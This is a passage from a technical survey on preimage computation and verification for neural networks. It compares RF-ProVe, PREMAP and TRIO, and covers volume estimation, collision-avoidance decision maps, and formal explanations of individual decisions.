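3. Take one tree at a time and keep the leaves whose training samples all have the property.
4. Draw n fresh samples inside each of these leaves and discard the leaf if any sample lacks the property.
5. Remove boxes that lie inside other boxes, then estimate the coverage from new random inputs. Stop if it has reached the target; otherwise continue with the next tree.

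RF-ProVe pools the boxes from the trees in a random forest, so one tree's boxes can cover a part of the preimage that another tree's boxes miss. An ordinary random forest instead classifies an input by a vote among its trees.

Without the fourth step, 3.5% of the returned region was wrong for the *lunarlander* controller and 3.4% for *dubinsrejoin*, compared with 0.3% for both when the step was included. The step also reduced the number of boxes from 190 to 42 for *lunarlander* and from 308 to 136 for *dubinsrejoin*, at similar coverage.

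### What the theorems guarantee

The purity of a box is the share of its volume that has the property. RF-ProVe's purity result is the calculation above, solved for n. If a box passes a test with

n ≥ ln(δ)/ln(R)

independent uniform samples, its purity is at least R with confidence 1 − δ. The experiments used R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, which gives 1,379 samples. The result holds for any network.

RF-ProVe doesn't always meet the conditions. If a leaf already contains n training samples, the algorithm accepts it without drawing fresh ones, although the tree used those samples to set the leaf's edges. It also uses the same δ however many boxes it tests. A correction for 1,024 boxes, like the one in ε-ProVe, would raise n to about 2,760. The theorem also limits the wrong share of the combined region to 1 − R, but its proof adds up the volumes of the boxes as if they never overlapped. Two boxes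 that share most of their good volume but have separate bad corners can together have nearly twice the bad share of either one. These gaps are easy to close, and the measured errors stayed within the 0.5% limit.

The coverage theorem is much further from practice. It assumes that the exact preimage consists of separate boxes, each at least kξ wide in every direction, where k ≥ 3 and ξ = 2^(−D) is the resolution of trees of depth D. It also requires more than n/ξ^N training samples, where N is the number of inputs. Under these conditions, RF-ProVe covers at least a fraction ((k − 2)/k)^N of the preimage with high probability.

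At the depth of 5 used in the experiments, ξ is 1/32 of the domain's width. Even with two inputs, the theorem would require 1.4 million training samples instead of 20,000, and with eight inputs about 10^15. Guaranteeing 90% coverage with eight inputs would also require k to be at least 153, which makes each box wider than the whole domain. The example network violates the first assumption too, because finitely many boxes can't fill a band with slanted edges. The reported coverage therefore comes from the estimate based on random inputs. The true coverage may be slightly lower, because the algorithm stops as soon as this estimate reaches the target.

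### How RF-ProVe compares

The experiments used the collision-avoidance networks and controllers from the PREMAP experiments. The target coverage was 75% for *lunarlander* and 90% for the other two tasks in the table.

| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Wrongly included | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| Collision avoidance | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
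| Collision avoidance | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| *lunarlander* | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 |
| *lunarlander* | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 |
| *lunarlander* | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
| *dubinsrejoin* | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| *dubinsrejoin* | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| *dubinsrejoin* | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

RF-ProVe's advantage is largest on *dubinsrejoin*, where PREMAP missed the target and ε-ProVe ran out of memory. The piece counts are not quite comparable, because PREMAP's polytopes can have slanted faces and don't overlap, while RF-ProVe's boxes can overlap. On synthetic problems with up to 30 inputs, coverage stayed above 75% and the error below 5%. The paper leaves out image networks, on the grounds that boxes of pixel values mean little for safety.

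A verifier could check each of the 136 boxes afterwards, and the boxes it proves would form a true under-approximation. Sampling can also be used inside a verifier. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses sampled estimates to tighten linear relaxations, so the bounds hold with high probability but are not guaranteed.

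All of these guarantees concern volume, which may have little to do with how often a system receives an input. The difference is especially large for recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most conceivable hidden states never occur, so uniform sampling counts violations that can't happen. They train a classifier to recognize the states that a controller can reach and count violations only among those, so the result depends on the classifier as well as the samples.

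### Networks with an inverse

The other way to avoid costly bounds is to change the network. Invertible networks are the oldest option. *Generative Design of a Gas Turbine Combustor Using Invertible Neural Networks* (2026) uses a common design, the coupling block, which splits its input into halves u1 and u2 and computes

v1 = u1 · exp(s2(u2)) + t2(u2)
v2 = u2 · exp(s1(v1)) + t1(v1)

Given v1 and v2, we can solve the second equation for u2 and then the first for u1. The functions s1, s2, t1 and t2 can be arbitrary neural networks, because inverting the block only requires evaluating them in the forward direction.

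In these networks, each output comes from exactly one input. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) describes them as homeomorphisms, continuous maps with a continuous inverse, which can stretch and bend a region but can't split it or merge it with another. A single threshold on one output of such a network therefore divides the whole plane into one accepted piece and one rejected piece. The example network rejects on both sides of its band, so no invertible network with a single threshold can reproduce it. An ordinary residual network can, because it can compute |x| as x + 2ReLU(−x).

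Engineers sometimes want a preimage that is a single piece. *PolarNet* (2026) models Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system settles at a resting point. It computes V(x) = ‖Ψ(x)‖² with an invertible network Ψ, so V has a single minimum and every set {x : V(x) ≤ c} is a deformed ball.

### TRIO: preimages made of ellipsoids

Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, introduced TRIO, a network that allows several separate pieces. It has one output and Q components:

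F(x) = the smallest of β_r + φ_r(d_r(x)) for r = 1, …, Q
d_r(x) = √((x − c_r)ᵀ A_r (x − c_r))

Here d_r is the distance from a learned centre c_r, stretched by a positive definite matrix A_r so that points at equal distance form an ellipsoid. The function φ_r starts at 0 and increases without limit, and β_r is the component's lowest value. Training fits all of these to data by minimizing the squared error.

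To find where F(x) ≤ g, we use the fact that the smallest of several numbers is at most g exactly when at least one of them is. For component r this means φ_r(d_r(x)) ≤ g − β_r. If β_r > g, no input qualifies. Otherwise, since φ_r is increasing, the condition becomes

d_r(x) ≤ φ_r⁻¹(g − β_r)

which describes an ellipsoid. The preimage is therefore a union of at most Q ellipsoids, cut off at the edges of the domain. Even if φ_r is a large neural network, we only have to solve one equation in one unknown to find each ellipsoid's size.

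A single component can nearly reproduce the example network's band, where |x1 − x2| ≤ 1. With β = 0, φ(d) = d and

d² = (x1 − x2)² + 0.01((x1 − 1)² + (x2 − 1)²)

the set d ≤ 1 is a long ellipse along the diagonal. Inside the box it covers an area of 2.993 out of 3. The two rejected triangles are harder to describe, because the set where F(x) > g is what remains after removing the ellipsoids. TRIO's simple geometry applies only to the "at most g" side.

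The ellipsoids also make it easy to find the input in a preimage that minimizes a linear objective aᵀx. The smallest value of aᵀx on an ellipsoid of radius R_r is aᵀc_r − R_r√(aᵀA_r⁻¹a). If the domain has no limits, the smallest of these values across the components is the global optimum.

### How well TRIO can approximate a function

Hess and Feuerriegel prove that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded domain and any ε > 0, some TRIO network with finitely many components differs from f by less than ε everywhere. For every g, the preimage from this same network contains all inputs with f(x) ≤ g and none with f(x) > g + ε. The proof places centres c_r throughout the domain and gives each a steep bowl with its bottom near f(c_r), so that the lowest bowl at each input approximates f there. However, ε limits only the error in the output, so where f is nearly flat around g, even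 a tiny ε can shift the edge of the preimage a long way.

If f changes by at most L per unit of distance and every input lies within h of a centre, the error can be as low as Lh. Covering a domain with d inputs this finely takes a number of centres proportional to h^(−d), so the error shrinks at the rate O(Q^(−1/d)). Halving this bound takes four times as many components with two inputs, 32 times as many with five, and about 10^236 times as many for a 784-pixel image. Training can do better when ellipsoids fit the function well, as they do for the band, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will for images.

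### What the TRIO experiments show

The experiments cover only problems with two or five inputs. For a two-input test function with several valleys, TRIO's preimage took 0.01 seconds to extract and had an overlap of 0.96 (shared area divided by the area of the union) with the true one. The 2025 version of PREMAP, applied to a ReLU network of similar size, reached 0.80 after 228 seconds. These times exclude training. PREMAP is also a weak baseline here, because the ReLU network was small enough for an exact method. It had 85 neurons and, by Vincent and Schwager's estimate, only about 7,000 linear regions.

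TRIO was about as accurate as an ordinary smooth network on the easiest of a family of increasingly wavy functions. On the hardest, TRIO was clearly better, with an overlap with the true preimage of 0.84, compared with 0.75 for the smooth network. All of these networks had only about 1,200 parameters. When Hess and Feuerriegel enlarged the functions φ_r until TRIO had 500,000 parameters, each query still took 14 milliseconds. But they kept the number of ellipsoids at 128, so the extra parameters couldn't add new pieces to the preimage.

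The most realistic test was to maximize the renewable power fed into a simulated electricity grid at five points without overloading it. TRIO found its optimum in 7 milliseconds and averaged 109.5 megawatts, and all its solutions passed the simulator's check. A local search through an ordinary smooth network took 0.22 seconds and reached 112.0 megawatts, also without overloading the grid. TRIO delivered about 2% less power than the local search because its optimum is global only for its own learned model of the grid.

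### A replacement model

TRIO inverts a network that engineers train in place of an ordinary one, and doesn't analyse a network already in use. Engineers could train TRIO to imitate a deployed network, but its exact preimage would then describe the imitation, as with the Bernstein network that imitated TinyBERT. The ellipse above shows the difference, because it leaves out the input (1, 0.002), which the example network accepts.

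Comparing the two networks on fresh random inputs can put an upper bound on the share of the domain where they disagree, using the same calculation as for a box. But it can't rule out a small region where they disagree on every input.

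## Measuring and mapping a decision region

Most methods for computing or bounding a preimage return a list of polytopes, each described by linear inequalities. We can draw these polytopes when the network has two inputs, but with more inputs we have to work out from the inequalities what the region looks like, how many separate pieces it has and how much of the input domain it fills.

### Slices and projections

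To take a slice of the region, we fix some inputs and plot the region over the others. Let u be the inputs we plot and v the ones we fix, and write a polytope as {(u, v) : Au + Bv ≤ b}. The slice at v is {u : Au ≤ b − Bv}, which is another polytope with the same number of inequalities.

We can also slice the network by fixing an input before computing the preimage. Matoba and Fleuret did this to draw a collision-avoidance network with three inputs, which are two distances and the angle ψ between the aircraft. They multiplied the angle's weights by the chosen ψ and added the results to the first layer's biases, which left a network with two inputs. This takes much less computation than finding the full preimage, but it must be repeated for each new angle.

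A single slice can give the wrong impression of a region. With x2 fixed at 0.5, the example network rejects when x1 > 1.5. At x2 = 1.5 it rejects when x1 < 0.5, and at x2 = 1 it rejects nothing. No slice at a fixed x2 shows both rejected triangles, because one lies below x2 = 1 and the other above it.

A projection shows every u for which at least one v gives the decision. We can project each polytope separately and take the union of the results. Fourier–Motzkin elimination removes the unwanted inputs but quickly becomes slow, as described earlier. Projecting onto a single input takes only two linear programs per polytope, one to find the input's smallest value and one to find its largest.

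Projecting the example's rejected region onto x1 gives every value except 1, because for each of those values of x1, some value of x2 leads to rejection. A value missing from this projection is safe, meaning that the network accepts it whatever x2 is, so x1 = 1 is the only safe reading of the first sensor. Projecting the accepted region instead gives the whole interval from 0 to 2, since the network accepts every x1 when x2 has the same value, and so doesn't identify the safe reading.

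### Connected pieces and boundaries

Two polytopes touch if some input satisfies both lists of inequalities, which a linear program can check. Since polytopes are convex, we can move in a straight line from any input in one to the shared input, and then to any input in the other, without leaving the region. A connected piece of the region is therefore a group of polytopes linked by touching pairs. Finding all the pieces takes at most n(n − 1)/2 linear programs for n polytopes, or 8,515 for the 131 polytopes of an average exact preimage in the collision-avoidance experiments.

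In the example network, the two halves of the band share the diagonal, so the accepted region is one piece. One rejected triangle requires x1 − x2 ≥ 1 and the other requires x2 − x1 ≥ 1. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2, so no input satisfies both, and the rejected region has two pieces.

Approximations can change the number of pieces. The squares [0,1]×[0,1] and [1,2]×[1,2] under-approximate the accepted band and touch only at (1,1). If they were slightly smaller, the band would appear to have two pieces. The other two quarters of the box over-approximate the rejected region. They also touch at (1,1), so the two triangles appear to be connected. Two conclusions are still safe:

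- Inputs in the same piece of an under-approximation belong to the same piece of the true region.
- Inputs in the true region that lie in different pieces of an over-approximation belong to different pieces of the true region.

In an exact preimage, the meaning of each face depends on where its inequality comes from. An inequality from the input domain gives an edge of the box. An inequality from a neuron's sign gives a seam between two linear pieces, and the decision normally stays the same across it. An inequality from the output set, such as y_i ≥ y_j, gives a decision boundary with class j on the other side. In the half-band 0 ≤ x1 − x2 ≤ 1, the face x1 = x2 is a seam and x1 − x2 = 1 is a boundary. The faces of an approximation show the decision boundary's position only roughly, because the boundary runs through the gap between the inside and outside sets.

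Forets and Schilling suggest computing the preimage of a narrow set of outputs around the decision boundary and sampling inputs from it to judge whether the network's uncertainty there is reasonable. They write that this preimage contains all inputs whose decision would change with a small perturbation. Whether it does depends on how steeply the network's output changes with its input. Multiplying the example's score by 100 would leave every decision the same, but an input with |x1 − x2| = 0.95 would score 5 instead of 0.05 and no longer count as a near-tie, although it would be as close to the boundary as before.

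Preimages can also map a network that predicts a number. For their network that approximates x²/20, Forets and Schilling divided the outputs from 0 to 20 into 20 equal intervals and plotted the preimage of each, much like a contour map. They then asked which inputs give an output between 100 and 105. The training inputs ranged only from −20 to 20, so they could not use the data to decide where to look. The preimage consisted of two intervals, from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48. For the true parabola, the intervals are −45.83 to −44.72 and 44.72 to 45.83. The network's curve also has two arms, but outside the training range they rise too slowly and are not symmetric.

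### Maps of a collision-avoidance network

An encounter plot shows which advisory a collision-avoidance network gives for each relative position of the other aircraft, at one approach angle. Julian and Kochenderfer drew such plots by running their network on a fine grid of points. Matoba and Fleuret drew theirs from the exact preimages of the five advisories under the 16-neuron network mentioned earlier, which is about 96% accurate. If all 16 neurons are in one layer, the map has at most 137 linear regions.

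Matoba and Fleuret noticed that one of Julian and Kochenderfer's plots shows islands of "strong right" surrounded by "weak right". The plotted network was highly accurate, but the lookup table it was trained to reproduce has no such islands. A pilot could receive "strong right", then "weak right" as the danger falls, and then "strong right" again while the danger is still falling. Matoba and Fleuret therefore consider a plausible map more important than small differences in accuracy. They add that the lookup table is also imperfect, because its coarse grid produces jagged boundaries that make no physical sense.

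With polytopes, a program could search for such islands. It would find the connected pieces of "strong right" and check which advisory lies across each boundary face. A piece that borders only "weak right" and doesn't reach the edge of the domain is an island.

However, these islands appeared in a plot made from a grid, so finding them didn't require an exact map. An exact map can rule out further islands, but Matoba and Fleuret's map covers only their own smaller network at a single angle, so we can't use it to count the islands in Julian and Kochenderfer's network.

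A grid can miss anything that fits between its points. Matoba and Fleuret's plot covers about 35,000 by 30,000 feet. A grid over it with a spacing of 100 feet has 105,651 points, but it can still miss an island less than 100 feet across, or a strip of any length that is narrower than 100 feet and runs parallel to the rows. A grid can also make two regions look like one if the gap between them is narrow, or make one region look split at a narrow neck. Halving the spacing takes about four times as many points with two inputs and eight times as many with three.

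The same problem affects Matoba and Fleuret's counts of grid cells whose corners disagree. Different decisions at the corners prove that a boundary crosses the cell, but a boundary can also cross a cell whose corners agree, so the true shares may be higher. Running a verifier on each cell avoids this problem. It accounts for every input in the cell, so it can't miss an island, though it may list advisories that never occur there.

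### Adding up volumes

We can measure a region by adding the volumes of its polytopes if they don't overlap. The accepted squares [0,1]×[0,1] and [0.5,1.5]×[0.5,1.5] each have area 1 but share an area of 0.25, so they cover 1.75 rather than 2. With many overlapping polytopes, correcting for every shared part becomes impractical. PREMAP avoids this by producing what Zhang and colleagues call a disjoint union of polytopes, which overlap at most along shared faces.

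One way to compute the exact volume of a polytope is to find its corners and divide it into simplices, the equivalents of triangles in any number of dimensions. A simplex in d dimensions with corners v_0, …, v_d has volume

|det(v_1 − v_0, …, v_d − v_0)| / d!

The half-band 0 ≤ x1 − x2 ≤ 1 has corners (0,0), (1,0), (2,1) and (2,2). A cut from (1,0) to (2,2) splits it into triangles of area 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5, as before.

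Measuring the polytopes from their corners works only with few input variables, because the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of variables. A box has 256 corners with eight variables and 2^784 with the 784 pixels of a digit image. The alternative is to sample random points from the domain and count how many fall in the polytopes. If the polytopes' true share of the domain is q, the standard error with N samples is √(q(1 − q)/N), whatever the number of variables. For a share of 90% and 10,000 samples, it is 0.3 percentage points.

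### Proving that a given share of inputs gives the decision

A quantitative property specifies an input set X, an output set Y and a share p between 0 and 1. It holds if

vol(f⁻¹(Y) ∩ X) / vol(X) ≥ p

On the whole box, the example network has the property "accept" for p = 0.75 but not for p = 0.8.

PREMAP's algorithm for checking such a property works as follows when X is a box:

1. Compute an under-approximation of the preimage within X.
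2. Compare its volume with p × vol(X). If it is at least as large, return True.
3. If the sign of every neuron is fixed in every part and the volume is still too small, return False. The linear bounds are then exact, and so is the preimage.
4. Otherwise, split a part and repeat from step 2, or return Unknown on reaching the limit on splits.

If X is another polytope, the algorithm encloses it in a box and adds the inequalities of X to every polytope it computes.

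Zhang and colleagues claim that the algorithm is sound, meaning that the property holds whenever it returns True. With neuron splits, they also claim that it is complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer and that False is correct too. Completeness requires that the number of splits be unlimited. A controller with 128 neurons could need up to 2^128 parts, so in practice the algorithm reaches its limit on splits first and returns Unknown.

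Soundness depends on how the program measures volumes in step 2. The proof assumes the exact volume of the polytopes, but the algorithm printed in the 2025 paper estimates it from random samples. In an earlier version of the work, *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) pointed out that sampling alone can't give a sound guarantee. Their algorithm used samples only to decide when to compute the exact volume with Qhull, a geometry program, and returned True only if the exact volume was large enough.

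Sampling can make the program wrongly return True in step 2, where it tests whether the estimated coverage reaches the target. The 2025 paper says that sampling doesn't affect its guarantees because it only guides the choice of which part to split, but this is true of that choice and not of the test in step 2. Suppose the polytopes cover 89.8% of X, the target is 90%, and the program uses 10,000 samples. The estimate then reaches the target about one time in four. The risk is higher over a whole run because the program repeats the test after every split and stops the first time it passes.

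| Task | Varying inputs | Target share | Polytopes | Seconds | Share covered | Volume test in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking lot 1 | 2 | 95% | 2 | 0.9 | 95.2% | exact (2023) |
| Collision avoidance, "clear of conflict" | 3 | 90% | 6 | 5.6 | 90.8% | exact (2023) |
| *cartpole*, push left | 4 | 90% | 11 | 12.1 | 90.0% | sampled (2025) |
| *lunarlander*, fire main engine | 8 | 90% | 120 | 429.5 | 90.0% | sampled (2025) |

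In the collision-avoidance scenario, the other aircraft is below and descending while the pilot's own aircraft climbs, so "clear of conflict" is always correct. Zhang and colleagues described the 90.8% figure as exact in 2023, and the 2025 paper repeats it, so the network gives the correct advisory for at least that share of the input set. It may give wrong advisories for some of the other 9.2%, or the linear bounds may be too loose to prove that its advisories there are correct.

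In the lander scenario, the craft is above the pad, slightly left of centre, and falling fast, so the controller should fire the main engine. The covered share is 90.0%, right at the target, so even a small sampling error could put the true value below 90%. Computing the exact volumes of the 120 polytopes would settle the question. If a statistical guarantee is enough, engineers can get one almost immediately by running the controller on random inputs, without any polytopes. Spending 429 seconds on the polytopes is worthwhile only if engineers compute their volumes exactly or need them for something else.

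PREMAP's algorithm can return False only after fixing every neuron, but an over-approximation can refute a property much sooner. If the over-approximation fills less than a share p of X, so does the preimage inside it. One over-approximation of the example's band had an area of 3.5, or 87.5% of the box, which rules out p = 0.9 without any splits. Together with the earlier lower bound of 50%, this puts the band's share of the box between 50% and 87.5%.

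### Comparison with a verifier

Zhang and colleagues also ran PREMAP and the verifier α,β-CROWN on the same four problems. Two are the earlier queries about the pole-balancing controller, one over a narrow range of the pole's angular velocity and one over a wide range. The other two concern a digit classifier, with different limits on how much noise can change each pixel.

| Problem | Verifier's answer | Verifier, seconds | PREMAP's coverage | Polytopes | PREMAP, seconds |
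|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *cartpole*, narrow range | yes | 3.3 | 100% | 1 | 1.1 |
| *cartpole*, wide range | no | 6.9 | 94.9% | 2 | 3.6 |
| Digit, noise up to 0.026 | yes | 3.4 | 100% | 1 | 2.6 |
| Digit, noise up to 0.04 | unknown | 267.1 | 100% | 2 | 3.0 |

On the wide *cartpole* range, where the verifier returns "no", PREMAP produces two polytopes in which the property is certain to hold. They cover 94.9% of the exact preimage, the set of inputs in the domain for which the property holds. If that set were half of the domain, the polytopes would cover about 47% of the domain. We would also need to know the preimage's share of the domain to find out how common violations are.

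In the last row, PREMAP took three seconds on a problem that the verifier couldn't settle in more than four minutes. But PREMAP's 100% doesn't prove that the classifier is robust, because it comes from random samples. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this with the words "up to sampling error".

With 784 inputs, a polytope can miss part of the domain that random samples will practically never reach. Suppose a linear bound gives every pixel the same weight, and each pixel can move up or down by up to r. The bound is lowest when all pixels move as far as they can in the same direction, which changes their sum by 784r. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the sum is only about 16r. The worst case is therefore about 48 standard deviations from the average, and the bound could be negative near it but positive for every sampled image.

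One more check could turn the 100% into a proof of robustness. A digit classifier has nine margins, one for each wrong digit. If the bounds on all nine stay at or above 0 throughout both parts, and the parts leave no gap between them, the classifier is robust on the whole domain. Linear programs can test this quickly, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test. It would probably have failed, because α,β-CROWN found no proof even though it uses the same kind of bounds and also splits neurons.

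### Volume is not probability

The example network accepts 75% of the box. It would also accept 75% of the inputs it receives if they were spread evenly over the box, but an uneven spread can change that share. Suppose the first sensor is stuck at 2 and the second is equally likely to show any value from 0 to 2. The network then accepts only when x2 ≥ 1, which is half the time.

The preimage doesn't depend on how the inputs are distributed, but the probability of a decision does. If the distribution has a density, this probability is the integral of the density over the decision region, and we can add up the integrals over polytopes that don't overlap. For example, suppose 90% of inputs fall in the two diagonal quarters of the box and 10% in the other two, spread evenly within each quarter. The network accepts everything in the diagonal quarters and half of the others, so the probability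 of acceptance is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. With the percentages reversed, it is 55%. Integrating over an under-approximation of the region gives a lower bound on the probability, which is only as reliable as the assumed distribution.

The volume share also depends on the domain. On [0,3]×[0,3], for example, the network accepts only 56% of the volume, so a share such as 90.8% means little unless we know the domain.

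An advisory's share of the input volume also depends on the choice of coordinates. ACAS Xu represents the other aircraft's position by distance and angle, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer's network uses two perpendicular distances. Of all positions within some maximum distance, those in the nearer half of that range make up 50% of the volume in the first system but only 25% in the second. Two networks could therefore give identical advice at every position and still have different volume shares for the same advisory.

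## Explaining a single decision from its preimage

A rejected loan applicant wants to know about their own application rather than the whole region of rejected inputs. Three common questions about a single input x can be expressed as set operations on preimages. Let P be the set of inputs that get the same decision as x, and let Q be the rest of the input domain. Each number in an input is called a feature.

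| Question | Set operation | Under-approximation | Over-approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features suffice for the decision, whatever the others are? | Fix them and test whether the whole slice lies in P | of P: can prove that they suffice | of P: can prove that they don't |
| How far can the features move together? | Find a box around x that lies in P | of P: any box inside it is safe | of P: any box that sticks out is unsafe |
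| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | Find the point of Q nearest to x | of Q: gives a real reversal, perhaps not the nearest | of Q: gives a distance within which no reversal exists |

### Features that suffice

A set S of features is a sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, for the decision at x if the network makes the same decision for every input in the domain that agrees with x on S. The reason is minimal if dropping any one feature from S breaks this guarantee. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses verifiers to check both properties.

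At (1, 0.2) the example network accepts with a score of 0.2. If we fix x1 = 1 and let x2 range from 0 to 2, the readings never differ by more than 1, so x1 = 1 is sufficient for acceptance. The two accepted squares from earlier prove this, since [0,1]×[0,1] covers the slice up to x2 = 1 and [1,2]×[1,2] covers the rest. If we fix x2 = 0.2 instead, the network rejects when x1 exceeds 1.2, so x2 = 0.2 is not sufficient.

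Projections give the same answer. S suffices exactly when the values of x on S lie outside the projection of Q onto S. The rejected region's projection onto x1 contains every value except 1, so at (1.5, 0.8) neither reading is enough on its own, and the only sufficient reason contains both.

At (1,1) either reading suffices, so an input can have several minimal reasons. These can differ in length. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one feature suffices by itself and two others suffice together. Both reasons are minimal, and a search that tests features in an unlucky order returns the longer one.

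### Boxes inside the decision region

A box inside P gives a range for each feature, and all the features can vary within their ranges at once. The network accepts every point in [0.5,1.5]×[0.5,1.5] because the two readings there differ by at most 1. This box explains the decision at (1,1) by showing that the outcome stays the same when both sensors drift by up to 0.5 in any direction.

In general, the network accepts all of [a,b]×[c,d] exactly when b − c ≤ 1 and d − a ≤ 1. Adding these inequalities shows that the box's width and height sum to at most 2, so its area is at most 1. Every square [a,a+1]×[a,a+1] in the domain reaches that area, so there is no single largest box. The choice of box matters for (1, 0.2), which lies in the accepted square [0.1,1.1]×[0.1,1.1] but close to two of its edges. An accepted square centred on (1, 0.2) can extend only 0.1 in each direction.

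A sufficient reason is an extreme case of such a box, with no width in the fixed features and full width in the others. For example, the reason x1 = 1 is the box [1,1]×[0,2], which has no area.

Checking a given box against one polytope is easy, because each inequality only has to hold at the corner where it is tightest. Finding a large box is harder, and *LEVIS* (2024) treats this as the main problem, searching for the largest region in which every output passes verification.

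An over-approximation of P gives a different kind of explanation, a condition that every input with this decision must meet. Forets and Schilling repeat an old experiment on a small network that approximates exclusive-or, so its output should be near 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is near 1. They pass intervals forward and backward through the layers until the intervals stop shrinking. The resulting intervals show that if the first input is between 0.8 and 1 and the output is at least 0.5, the second input must be at most 0.41. (Their text gives a range for the first input that includes 0, but the rule fails there because the printed weights give an output of about 0.78 at (0,1).) The preimages of their parabola network, described earlier, give exact conditions of the same kind.

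### The smallest change that reverses a decision

At (2, 0.5) the readings differ by 1.5, and the example network rejects the input. The nearest accepted input is (1.75, 0.75), a straight-line distance of about 0.35 away. Each reading has moved by 0.25 there, and the score is exactly 0.

When Q is given as a list of polytopes, we find the point nearest to x in each one and keep the closest. Each search is a quadratic program, a standard kind of problem, which here minimizes a squared distance subject to linear inequalities. In our example, one half of the accepted band gives (1.75, 0.75), and the other half gives (1.25, 1.25) at a distance of 1.06. Forets and Schilling suggest searching a preimage for the input that is best by some other objective, and closeness to x is one such objective.

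The answer depends on how we measure change. If we add up the changes to both readings, (1.5, 0.5), (2, 1) and every input between them all require a total change of 0.5. If only the first sensor is adjustable, we search the slice x2 = 0.5 and get (1.5, 0.5). We would use the same kind of slice for an applicant, who can't change their age. We can also require a safety margin by changing the output set. For a score of at least 0.2, the nearest input is (1.65, 0.85).

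Approximations of the preimage give upper and lower bounds on the distance to the nearest accepted input. The two accepted squares give the reversal (2,1), which is 0.5 away. Suppose a loose over-approximation guarantees only that accepted inputs satisfy x1 − x2 ≤ 1.2. The nearest point satisfying this condition is (1.85, 0.65), at a distance of 0.21. The network rejects that input, but no closer input can be accepted, so the true distance is between 0.21 and 0.5.

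An accepted input may have no nearest rejected input. The shortest path from (1, 0.2) to the rejected region ends at (1.1, 0.1), where the score is 0 and the network still accepts. Any step further in the same direction leads to rejection, so the distance of 0.14 is well defined, but no rejected input lies exactly that far away.

### Covering part of an image

A common way to explain an image classifier is to cover part of the picture and see whether the classification changes. The result depends on what covers that part. A grey or black square may itself affect the classification, so designers try to find a neutral pattern that keeps the picture similar to real ones. Björklund and colleagues avoid this choice by considering every possible filling of the covered patch. They fix the pixels outside the patch and let those inside take any colour. The preimage is the set of fillings for which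 the network's decision stays the same. If it contains every possible filling, the pixels outside the patch are a sufficient reason for the decision.

They applied the improved version of PREMAP to an image of the house number 5, using 4×4 patches on a grid. The image is 32×32 pixels, so 64 such patches cover it without overlap. Each patch has 48 free numbers (16 pixels with three colour values each). They mapped three quantities for each position.

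The first map shows the estimated volume of the true preimage, which is the share of random fillings that leave the classification unchanged. It was high across the image, which Björklund and colleagues interpreted as robustness to patches of this size. But the estimate comes from random fillings, which look like coloured noise, so it can't rule out a rare pattern that would change the classification and that an attacker might design.

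The second map shows how many parts PREMAP had to create by splitting. Patches around the 5 needed more parts, a sign that the network behaves less linearly there. The third map shows how much of the preimage the polytopes covered within ten minutes. Coverage stayed low for some patches, notably where two patches could turn the 5 into an 8.

That last pattern is suggestive, but it comes from a single image, and the experiment placed only one patch at a time. Low coverage means the linear bounds were too loose to prove more in the time allowed, which can happen even where no filling changes the decision. The maps are most useful for choosing where to look next. In larger tests on traffic signs and house numbers, patches near the centre were also harder than those near the edge, as expected when the sign or digit is in the middle.

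### Explanations from repeated verifier calls

Most formal explanation methods do not compute a preimage. The simplest starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, a verifier checks whether varying the free features within a small distance ε of the original input can change the decision. If it can, the method again fixes the feature it just freed. A digit image needs up to 784 verifier calls, one per pixel.

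*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) speeds this up by testing pixels in batches, reusing the splits from earlier calls, and starting each search for a counterexample from the result of the previous one. This cut the average time on the smallest network in the table from 183 seconds to 21.

| Network for digit images | ReLU neurons | Largest change per pixel (ε) | Pixels in the explanation | Seconds per image |
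|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 |
| Fully connected | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 613 |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 4,447 |

The last row averages only three images. It also uses a weaker definition of an explanation, which De Palma and colleagues introduced because verifiers often run out of time on large networks. Under the usual definition, a pixel joins the explanation whenever the verifier fails to prove that it can vary without changing the decision. On the largest network, this took four hours per image and produced explanations of 452 pixels, with no counterexample for any of them, so many may be unnecessary. The new definition lets undecided pixels vary while the verifier tests the rest. This makes counterexamples easier to find, and the method found them for 207 of the 457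 pixels.

Such a counterexample may also depend on changes to the undecided pixels, so it doesn't prove that the pixel is needed. In De Palma and colleagues' nine-feature example, the eighth feature could vary freely under the usual definition but became part of the explanation under the new one.

### Explanations from linear bounds

Even if each feature passes its own test, freeing several at once may not be safe. For example, suppose the input is (1.5, 0.8) and each reading can move by at most 0.2. If only one reading moves, the difference between them is at most 0.9 and the network accepts. If both move, the difference can reach 1.1, where the network rejects.

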